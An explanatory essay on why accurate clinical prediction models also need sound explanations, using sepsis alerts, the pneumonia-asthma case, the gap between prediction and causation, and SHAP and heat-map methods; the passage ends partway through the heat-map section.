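# Why accurate predictions are not enough in health care: explanation and the trust of clinicians, patients and caregivers

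## What predictive models do in health care, and the argument that they must explain themselves

A predictive model in health care uses a patient's data to produce a diagnosis or estimate the chance of an outcome, such as death, readmission or a dangerous infection. Hospitals have long used simple models called early warning scores, which follow fixed rules. Newer models learn their rules from hundreds of thousands of past records, and many do well in their developers' tests. Far fewer make any difference to patients. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit*, report that clinicians never use the vast majority of published prediction models. A common explanation is that doctors, patients and families will not act on a prediction if they cannot see the reasons for it, so a model meant for care ought to explain its predictions.

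### A sepsis warning

Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a rise of about 4% in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals therefore want a warning before the signs become obvious, and many buy a prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic counted 731 hospitals running the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

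The model uses data already in the patient's record: age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier visits. Every 15 minutes, the software uses these to calculate a score between 0 and 100 for each adult in the emergency department or on a ward. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the staff. Someone then has to look at the patient and decide whether to take blood cultures, start antibiotics, or wait.

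*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a system that Duke University's hospital built for itself. Once an hour, the model estimates each emergency patient's chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Patients who score above 60% appear in red on a tablet that a specialist nurse watches. The nurse phones the emergency physician, and only the physician may decide that the patient needs treatment for sepsis. About one in five of these alarms is true. The physician therefore knows that the warning is probably false, but that ignoring a true one could lead to a patient's death.

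### How developers train and judge a model

Training starts from old records whose outcome is known. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues trained the Epic model on about 250,000 hospital encounters from early 2023. A rule labelled an encounter as sepsis if the patient had signs of infection together with failing organs. The training algorithm, called gradient boosting, then built a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It kept whichever signs helped predict the label, without any information about which ones matter medically. The team then tested the model on 198,494 later encounters, with the scores hidden from clinicians.

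Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area was 0.89 in the Massachusetts test, but it varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting to 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. At four other health systems, Wong and colleagues found values from 0.82 to 0.92.

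Those are respectable figures, and most alerts are still false, because most patients do not have sepsis. Take 1,000 encounters at the University of Michigan, of which about 41 involve sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of the cases flags about 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959 patients, which is about 163 people. The share of flagged patients who really develop sepsis, the positive predictive value, is then

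(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 0.13.

About seven in eight flagged patients are false alarms. Staff at the four systems would have to handle between 21 and 35 individual alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours.

Calibration is a separate measure of whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of an illness, about 20 of them should develop it. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 on the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even at high thresholds, no more than half of the patients who scored above the threshold had sepsis, so a doctor who presented the score to a family as a percentage risk would mislead them.

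A model's accuracy is always measured on certain patients, in a certain place, under a certain definition of the disease. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, see no reason to assume in advance that a model will work elsewhere, because hospitals differ in their patients, habits, equipment and record systems. In outside tests, the discrimination of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The second version does better, but the score threshold that catches 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If both hospitals set their alarms that way, a patient who scores 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not in Georgia.

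### Black boxes, and the people who face them

A black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from data to prediction, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Duke's model is a black box because of its complexity. It includes a recurrent neural network, a kind of model that processes measurements in sequence, and according to the information sheet for clinicians, it offers no rationale for a high score. Epic's first model was a penalised logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of a patient's findings, which a person could read in principle, but it was proprietary. For the second version, the company gives its customers full details of the development. A hospital may thus know a good deal about a model that its patients cannot examine, but knowing what goes into the model does not explain why a particular patient scored 71.

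Interpretation means working out what a prediction is based on and what it means for the patient. An explanation is what a system shows its users to help them do that, such as a list of factors, a heat map, similar cases or written text.

Clinicians, patients and caregivers may each need an explanation of a prediction. Clinicians act on the prediction and have to answer for what they do. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that staff must justify departures from usual treatment on both clinical and legal grounds. Patients consent to or refuse the care that follows, often without having seen the score. At Duke, an ethics board reviewed the project to protect patients, and the emergency doctors dealt with patients as they always had. Caregivers, the relatives or other unpaid people who look after a patient, help to make decisions or make them alone. A man with sepsis may be too confused to follow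 the conversation, so his daughter hears "high risk" and has to say what he would have wanted. One explanation is unlikely to serve both her and the doctor, who needs to know whether the score reflects an infection or a recent operation. She needs to know how likely her father is to recover, which a sepsis score is not designed to predict.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

Trust is an attitude in which the user expects the model to help them in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the model's output influence one's own judgement. Adoption is regular use of a model in real care, not just a stated willingness to use it. Any of the three can easily occur without the others, though much writing on medical AI treats them as if they go together.

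People can rely on a system without trusting it much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study from outside health care, found that students rated human instructors as more credible than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking people. Organisations can also adopt a system that their staff don't rely on. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had installed a pop-up warning that fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Adoption doesn't show that a model has earned trust, either. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, after several outside evaluations had found that it performed poorly. Hospital leaders usually decide whether to use a model, and the people who receive its alerts have to work with it.

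### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for explanation looks like this:

1. A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it.
2. People do not act on predictions they do not trust.
3. People do not trust predictions whose reasons they cannot see.
4. The explanations now available show those reasons.
5. The trust that people gain from them is warranted, because it follows the model's correctness.

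Therefore, models meant for care should explain their predictions to their users.

According to the first three premises, users will not trust a model unless they can see reasons for its predictions, will not act on the predictions without that trust, and will see no benefit unless they act. These premises alone would equally support giving users a plausible story unrelated to the model's calculation, provided that they believed it. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to rule this out. Premise 4 requires faithfulness, meaning that the explanation describes what produced the prediction. Premise 5 requires that explanations lead to appropriate reliance, in which people follow the model when it is better than their own judgement and not when it is worse.

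This argument is entirely about consequences. One could also argue that patients are owed reasons regardless of the effect on their care, and some writers interpret European data protection law as requiring this, though lawyers dispute that interpretation. The claim that patients are owed reasons does not depend on premise 2 or premise 3, and evidence about trust would not refute it.

### Where the argument came from

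The idea that medical programs should explain themselves is older than today's predictive models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used hand-written rules to advise physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use, at first to help with debugging. The group then realised that showing physicians the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) wrote that developers increasingly saw explanation as important for getting such programs accepted.

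Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asking them to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice was rated highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis was rated second lowest, at −0.45. They concluded that physicians would reject dogmatic advice however accurate it was, which is very nearly premise 3. This conclusion rests on opinions about systems that few of the respondents could have used, and 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing.

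MYCIN displayed the actual rule that had prompted its question, so premise 4 held more or less by construction. Models that learn from data have no such rule to display. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) offered a substitute called LIME, which approximates any model's behaviour around a single prediction with a simpler model that a person can read. The paper was not specifically about medicine, but it stated premise 2 outright, that users will not use a model or prediction they do not trust, and it proposed explanations as the remedy.

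Medical versions of this argument followed quickly. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) wrote that high accuracy alone does not get a system into routine use, and interviewed ten clinicians about the explanations they would need. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, called the lack of interpretability a key factor limiting wider adoption. The argument has changed little since. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer by Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), presents explanation as a way to foster trust and informed decisions. One of its examples is a sepsis forecast that clinicians must reconcile with what they see at the bedside.

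### Which premises are in dispute

Few people dispute that a prediction has to lead to action. Vollmer and colleagues add that there must be some decision the prediction could change, a condition the argument for explanation leaves out. Many models have no such decision to inform, and explaining their predictions would not create one.

Trust and action are less closely linked than premise 2 implies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Duke's nurses, for example, had instructions to phone about every high-risk patient, whatever they thought of the score.

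Premise 3 is the most criticized. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, took his title from the slogan that machine learning researchers used to justify their work on interpretability, and complained that few of them had asked doctors what they wanted. Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors use laboratory tests every day without knowing much about how they work, because they can rely on regulation to ensure that the results are sound. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports a related argument, that human minds are about as opaque as black-box models. Against this, Lipton notes that people who say humans cannot explain their decisions still ask each other for reasons. A further difficulty comes from the classic review *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as what guides reliance when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical. On that view, trust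 partly substitutes for seeing the reasons, so premise 3 has the relationship almost backwards.

Critics of premise 4 want more openness. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a black box has made its prediction. She argues for interpretable models, which are simple enough that a person can read how they reach a result. Her opponents reply that such models are often somewhat less accurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) takes the opposing view.

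The worry about premise 5 is that an explanation may lead people to trust a wrong prediction as readily as a right one. Research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that people who agree with an AI's conclusion look less closely at its reasoning. The experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) is more reassuring, at least about very bad models, because participants did not trust a classifier that was nearly always wrong, whichever explanation came with it. But explanations did not raise their reported trust in the accurate classifier. At Duke, where the screen gave no rationale, staff may have believed the model too readily in the first weeks, and they adjusted as they gained experience with it.

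## The difference between predicting an outcome and explaining it

A doctor who asks why a patient has a high risk score may want to know why the model produced that number, why the patient is in danger, or what would reduce the danger. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered. The argument for explanation conflates them. Its fourth premise is that available explanations show the reasons for a prediction, but it doesn't specify which question those reasons answer.

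### One patient and three questions

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The model gives each item in the patient's record a score and adds them up, so a reader can see which items raised the total most. The largest scores came from the counts of past admissions, which were 40 in all, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The next largest came from large doses of an antibiotic and of a drug for high blood pressure and angina.

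The model's risk estimate was 93% mainly because the patient had been in hospital so often, but frequent admissions don't show what is wrong with the patient. Caruana and colleagues had to infer from the drugs that the patient probably had heart disease and perhaps an infection that antibiotics were not clearing. The list also doesn't show how to lower the risk. Refusing the patient a bed would stop the admission count from rising but would not help the patient. A different antibiotic might help, but the developers did not build the model to compare treatments.

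Knowing why a patient is in danger doesn't always help with treatment. Old age is part of why people die of pneumonia, but doctors can't treat old age. Conversely, a clinical trial can show that a drug lowers a risk without showing why a particular patient faced that risk.

Questions about the model are the easiest to answer because anyone with access to it can change an input and run it again, which nobody can do with a patient. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) sorts questions into three levels: association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what happens if we act) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Hospital records show associations, but the question of what would lower a patient's risk is about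 intervention, so answering it requires either experiments or assumptions about what causes what.

### Building a model to predict, and building one to explain

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new observations. She uses "explanation" to mean a causal account of the world, which is different from an explanation that a doctor sees on a screen.

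The two aims can call for different models of the same data. When a model predicts a quantity such as blood pressure, its average squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

A model's expected prediction error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is variation that even the correct model could not predict. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance comes from estimating it on a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain an outcome tries to minimise bias, since the model has to match the causal theory, while one who wants to predict it tries to minimise the total error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the causally correct model has no bias but a variance of 6, because it requires many estimates from few patients. A cruder model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 1. The cruder model is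 causally incorrect but predicts better, because its error above the noise is 3 instead of 6.

Explanation and prediction can also require different variables. One of Shmueli's examples is the hypothesis that health insurance makes people use more health services. Sick people may be more eager to buy insurance, so a study that leaves out their true state of health can get the effect of insurance wrong. A model that only has to predict the number of visits can leave out health if insurance status predicts visits well enough.

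In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among people who analyse data. Members of the data modelling culture assume that a process of a certain form, such as a logistic regression, generated the data. They estimate its parameters and check whether the form fits. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown, search for any function that predicts the outcome, and judge it by its accuracy. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and he thought this had harmed the field.

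Leo Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression but not a black box of fifty decision trees. He accepted that doctors would choose interpretability over accuracy, but argued that the goal is accurate information and that a readable model can be a poor source of it. In a set of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. The regression ranked two variables as most important. Used on their own, those two had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone, so a doctor who took them as the reasons patients died would have learned very little about hepatitis.

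The forest identified two other variables, which turned out to be interchangeable for prediction. Either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better. Two equally accurate models could therefore base the same prediction on different variables, and their accuracy would not show which variable, if either, contributed to the deaths. The hepatitis data support the claim that more accurate models give more reliable information about which measurements are useful for prediction. This is weaker than Breiman's view that such models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

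Pearl objects that both of Breiman's cultures describe data, one with interpretable models and the other without. A regression could be read causally under the right assumptions, but making a model interpretable doesn't supply those assumptions. He also thinks that once a causal model has guided the analysis, an algorithm that nobody can interpret can safely do the predictive part. So in principle, a black box could estimate how each treatment would change a patient's risk, though the doctor could not follow the calculation.

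### The pneumonia models

The best-known medical example is a mid-1990s project that aimed to admit high-risk pneumonia patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, because home care is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight models built from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested on 4,352 more. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Their area under the curve was 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but on another their lead was only about 0.02.

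Another method learned if-then rules that people could read. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had considered more than accuracy, because the most accurate model may not have the balance of errors that an admission decision requires. Caruana recalls in a talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the rule-learning program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

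The team took the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. After some thought, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also often seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017, slides). Treating some errors as more serious than others did not protect against this rule, because the rule matched the past records.

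The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They knew of ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the same association, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

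The error came from the records, and people found it because the readable models had learned the pattern too. Using only a black box would have made it harder to find. Even so, people often tell this as a story about a black box, as Padmanabhan and colleagues do in their primer.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a generalised additive model, which draws a separate risk curve for each item in the record, and added a few terms for pairs of items. Its area under the curve was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also revealed two patterns that the earlier team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk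 of death. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but they had not confirmed it.

### Right about the past and deadly as a rule

Some invented numbers show how the same prediction can be correct and lethal. Of 10,000 past pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma. All of those go to intensive care, where 5% die; without it, 20% would. Of the other 9,000, 11% die under the ordinary hospital care they receive. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated. A test on new patients from the same hospitals would confirm this, since those hospitals still send patients with asthma to intensive care. Then one hospital starts sending home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%. For 10,000 similar patients, the result is:

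| Patients (invented numbers) | Deaths under past care | Deaths under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| 9,000 without asthma | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |
| All 10,000 | 1,040 | 1,190 |

The rule causes 150 extra deaths, all of them in the group with the lowest predicted risk. The model estimates

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05,

and the decision depends on

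P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20.

More records of the same kind would make the estimate of 5% more precise but would provide no information about the 20%. In the real project, the records came from hospital patients, so they offered no direct evidence of what happens at home. According to *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), the project had assumed that a patient with a low chance of dying in hospital would also have a low chance of dying at home. The paper describes what such models estimate as risk "under current care".

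In the invented example, whether asthma appears to raise or lower the risk of death depends on how often the hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care. If it sends a fraction q of them, their death rate in the records is (20 − 15q)%. When q is 0.6, the rate is 11%, and asthma seems to make no difference. Asthma would appear to raise the risk at a hospital that sends a smaller fraction and to lower it at one that sends a larger fraction, though the disease is the same at both.

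After the change, a hospital that kept checking its predictions would notice the problem, because 20% of the patients with asthma would die instead of the predicted 5%. Some harmful models would pass such a check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are not treated because their predicted survival is short, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model still ranks patients well. The paper also proves, for a simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, then acting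 on it has not changed the outcomes.

### Catching the error by reading the model

The usual lesson from the pneumonia case is that interpreting a model can expose errors that accuracy tests miss. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, also reports that interpretable models made the asthma error easier to notice and therefore fixable. The chest pain and lung disease patterns are further evidence, since the earlier team had worked with the same data without recognising them.

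Still, the rule showed only a pattern, and the doctors supplied the reason for it. They noticed the pattern because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. They could easily have missed one with the same flaw that matched their expectations. A jump in the risk of death at about age 86 in the 2015 model may be an example. Doctors would expect very old patients to die more often, but Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently and so raise their risk. They add that the jump may also be an artefact of the model. A hospital that attributed it to ageing itself might give up on these patients too soon.

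Models also become harder to read as they grow. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for experts to go through one by one. The readmission model had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues looked at its predictions for three patients instead of examining the whole model. They argue that sorting the terms by importance makes the model manageable to read, since fewer than 100 often matter for any one patient. Sorting helps a doctor with a single patient more than it helps someone searching the whole model for errors.

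Finding the error doesn't provide the correct score. The pneumonia model adds up scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. In the invented example, the model subtracts about 0.85 for asthma, which lowers the risk from 11% to 5%. It should add about 0.70 when the decision is whether to send someone home, but that figure can't be calculated from the records. Setting the asthma score to zero would put these patients at 11%, which is high enough to keep them in hospital under the 8% rule but only about half their real risk at home. Retraining the model without asthma is no safer, because the model could then subtract part of the same score for a related item, such as wheezing.

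Developers can look for such errors without reading the model by asking how doctors treated the patients in the records. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state in advance which treatment decision a model should support and what risk it estimates. This could catch flawed patterns that no one finds odd. But it depends on developers thinking of the right treatments, and the pneumonia team, which included doctors, discovered the problem only when it saw the rule, so it makes sense both to ask about treatment and to read the model.

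Interpretation helped developers and their medical colleagues here, at a project meeting, before any patient was at risk. After reading the rules, they rightly trusted accurate models less. That is a good reason to have interpretable models during development, but it provides little evidence about whether an explanation will lead a doctor at the bedside to act on a prediction.

### Factors in a prediction and causes to treat

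A feature that drives a prediction is not necessarily a cause that doctors should treat. Researchers in New Zealand used the records of more than 400,000 people to build a model called PREDICT, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes drugs to lower her blood pressure, and the model gave a risk of 11%. When they changed only the entry for the drugs, from yes to no, the risk fell to 8%. But she should not stop taking them. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who have had high blood pressure, who are at higher risk to begin with. The model did not include past episodes of high blood pressure, so the entry for the drugs was probably a proxy for them.

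Measuring more factors doesn't always reveal what causes an outcome. In a model of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The researchers warned against interpreting this as cause and effect, but some policy-makers at first did, and France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people. Smokers' risk probably looked lower because the model counted respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, separately. Its figure for smoking therefore excluded the harm that smoking does through those diseases.

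Developers sometimes try to avoid the difficulty by using only patients who had the same treatment. But doctors chose those patients for treatment, so they may differ from patients whose treatment is still undecided. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, though the stated primary aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

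The factors in a prediction can still be causes. Very high fever raised the predicted risk of death in the pneumonia model, and Caruana and colleagues note that it often signals a serious infection, which doctors can treat. Shmueli points out that predictive models can suggest new causal hypotheses. A factor's weight is a reason to investigate it, but a poor guide to how much treating it would help. A real cause can have a small weight, or one in the wrong direction, as asthma did.

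A model meant to guide treatment should estimate the patient's risk if treatment starts and if it doesn't, which van Geloven and colleagues call predictions under interventions. Randomised trials are the most direct source for these estimates, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary records need data on every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they must assume they haven't missed any. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) offers ways to build such models when many treatments are possible and doctors reassess the risk repeatedly, and it advises careful validation of the assumptions.

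### A true explanation that misleads

The effect of a blood test in the same pneumonia model is harder to explain. The test measures blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys are failing and in some other conditions. Most patients had no recorded value, either because no one had ordered the test or because staff had assumed the result was normal. The records showed these patients as zero, and the model lowered their predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

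Suppose that a screen tells a doctor "blood urea nitrogen not measured: lowers risk". This is completely true as a description of the model, and it meets premise 4's demand for faithfulness because the term is read directly from the model, not from an approximation of a black box. But leaving out a blood test doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, and a doctor who took the explanation as a fact about the disease might conclude that the patient's kidneys are fine when no one has checked them. Shmueli notes that missing data can help prediction when the gaps themselves carry information about the outcome, so developers have good reason to keep such terms.

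The missing test reflects a colleague's earlier judgement that the patient looked well. A doctor who also thinks the patient looks well may mistake a low score for independent confirmation, even though the score is partly based on the colleague's judgement.

The explanation was meant only to describe the model, so it's fair to say the mistake is the doctor's, but the words "lowers risk" make that mistake easy to make when deciding what to do for a patient. It would help to say "patients without this test died less often, probably because they looked healthier", but someone has to know the reason, which isn't in the model. Better explanation methods would not remove the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues expect people to misread explanations of black boxes in the same way, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that Shapley values, a common way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, may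 reflect an unmeasured factor instead of a cause.

### What philosophers ask of a medical explanation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether explaining and predicting are the same thing. Shmueli traces the confusion between them to an influential 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which equated the two. The asthma rule is a good counterexample because it predicts well without explaining anything about asthma.

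In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) review later accounts of explanation and ask what they require of medical AI. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim needs evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism that could produce it. There is plenty of statistical support for the claim that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, but no plausible mechanism. Intensive care is an obvious mechanism for protecting asthma patients, but the evidence that it did so is mostly the doctors' knowledge of how their hospitals worked. Even the accepted explanation of the asthma pattern is therefore a well-informed inference that the project did not test by experiment.

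Other accounts allow for looser kinds of cause. Kenneth Schaffner accepts that many medical causes only make an outcome more likely, but he distinguishes them from mere correlations, which cannot guide treatment in the same way. Ren Zong Qiu describes most diseases as the product of interacting factors, which gives doctors several places to intervene. On that view, a ranked list of separate factors leaves out how they affect one another. Some philosophers doubt that medical AI needs causal explanation, because medicine often works without known mechanisms.

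Mattioli and Pelillo draw three principles from this literature. Explanations should support intervention, they should suit the person who receives them, and researchers should test whether they lead to justified trust. The first principle makes sense for treatment decisions, but predictions have other uses. A nurse who gets a sepsis alarm first needs to know which patient to look at. A family planning for the months ahead may want the risk under current care, which is what an ordinary predictive model estimates. Mattioli and Pelillo allow for such uses, accepting that a list of contributing factors may be enough when the aim is to communicate a risk.

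Their own example of a better explanation falls short of their standard for treatment decisions. They prefer a system that shows a doctor a chest X-ray altered just enough to change the model's diagnosis over a heat map that only marks the areas linked to its output. The doctor learns more about the model from the altered image, but choosing a treatment requires knowing what would change the patient's lungs, not what would change the model's diagnosis. The same kind of explanation for the asthma model would be that this patient's predicted risk would be 11% instead of 5% without asthma. That is true of the model in the invented example, but a doctor who relied on it would send the patient home.

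## How a model's predictions are explained, and whether the explanations are true of the model

The truth of premise 4, that the available explanations show the reasons for a prediction, depends on the method that produces them. Some methods display the model's own calculation, while others approximate it afterwards. An explanation that describes the model wrongly can't help a doctor check it, and even an accurate one may reveal little about the patient, as in the asthma case.

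In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar observe that medicine has mostly adopted one kind of explanation, the list of factors, although researchers have developed several others.

### Models that a person can read

The simplest interpretable model is a point score. A nurse adds, say, two points for fast breathing, one for fever and three for confusion, then looks up how often past patients with that total got worse. The sum is the whole calculation, so she can check it by hand and see what it leaves out. If the patient had surgery an hour ago and the score doesn't include surgery, she knows to allow for that herself. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who could see from a transparent risk score that it leaves out how serious the current crime is.

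Additive models, such as the pneumonia model, use risk curves instead of points. Microsoft Research developed a widely used version, the explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that it explains each prediction exactly, because the numbers shown are the ones the model added to make it.

Some interpretable models are hard to follow. Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and Imrie and colleagues warn that the rationale of such models can still be too complex for their users.

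### Shapley values

A black-box model does not display its prediction as a sum of contributions from the patient's findings, so a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) constructs one. It divides the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline among the findings, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Suppose a sepsis model gives a baseline risk of 10%. High lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, raises the risk to 22% on its own. Low blood pressure alone raises it to 16%, and both together raise it to 40%. Each finding's share of the 30-point rise depends on which one enters the calculation first, so the method averages the shares from both orders.

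| Order of entry | Lactate adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 22 − 10 = 12 | 40 − 22 = 18 |
| Blood pressure first | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 12 |

The two averages add up to 30 points, the full rise from 10% to 40%. In general, if v(S) is the model's output when it has only the findings in the set S, then

Shapley value of finding i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

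where S contains the findings that entered before i. Twenty findings have more than a million possible combinations, so software usually relies on shortcuts or samples. It also needs some way to leave a finding out of a model that expects a value for it, and it typically fills the gap with values from other patients. The result therefore depends on who those patients are. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that the "average" patient in a dataset may not resemble a typical clinical case.

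The doctor sees a bar for each finding, showing how much it raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk, starting from the average. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, a model of coronary artery disease put one patient about 19 percentage points below the average risk. The type of chest pain lowered the estimate by 15 points, the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 14, and smaller contributions made up the rest.

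Such a chart does not show how findings work together. In the sepsis example, lactate alone adds 12 points and low blood pressure alone adds 6. The other 12 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. With normal blood pressure the model would have given 22%, but a doctor who sees "+12" beside low blood pressure might conclude that it would have given 28%. Another model, in which lactate alone gives 28% and low blood pressure alone gives 22%, would produce the same chart.

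In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that are both complete (the contributions add up to the change in the prediction) and linear (roughly, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations). For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for instance in identifying misleading features. The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they usually do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly to find out. One extra run with normal blood pressure would have given the doctor the 22%.

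### Heat maps

A list of factors doesn't work well for an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Developers usually explain image models with a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. Grad-CAM is a common way to draw one. An image network passes the picture through layers of pattern detectors, and the last layer produces a coarse grid for each pattern, showing where it occurred. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis responds to each pattern, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and enlarges the result to fit the X-ray.

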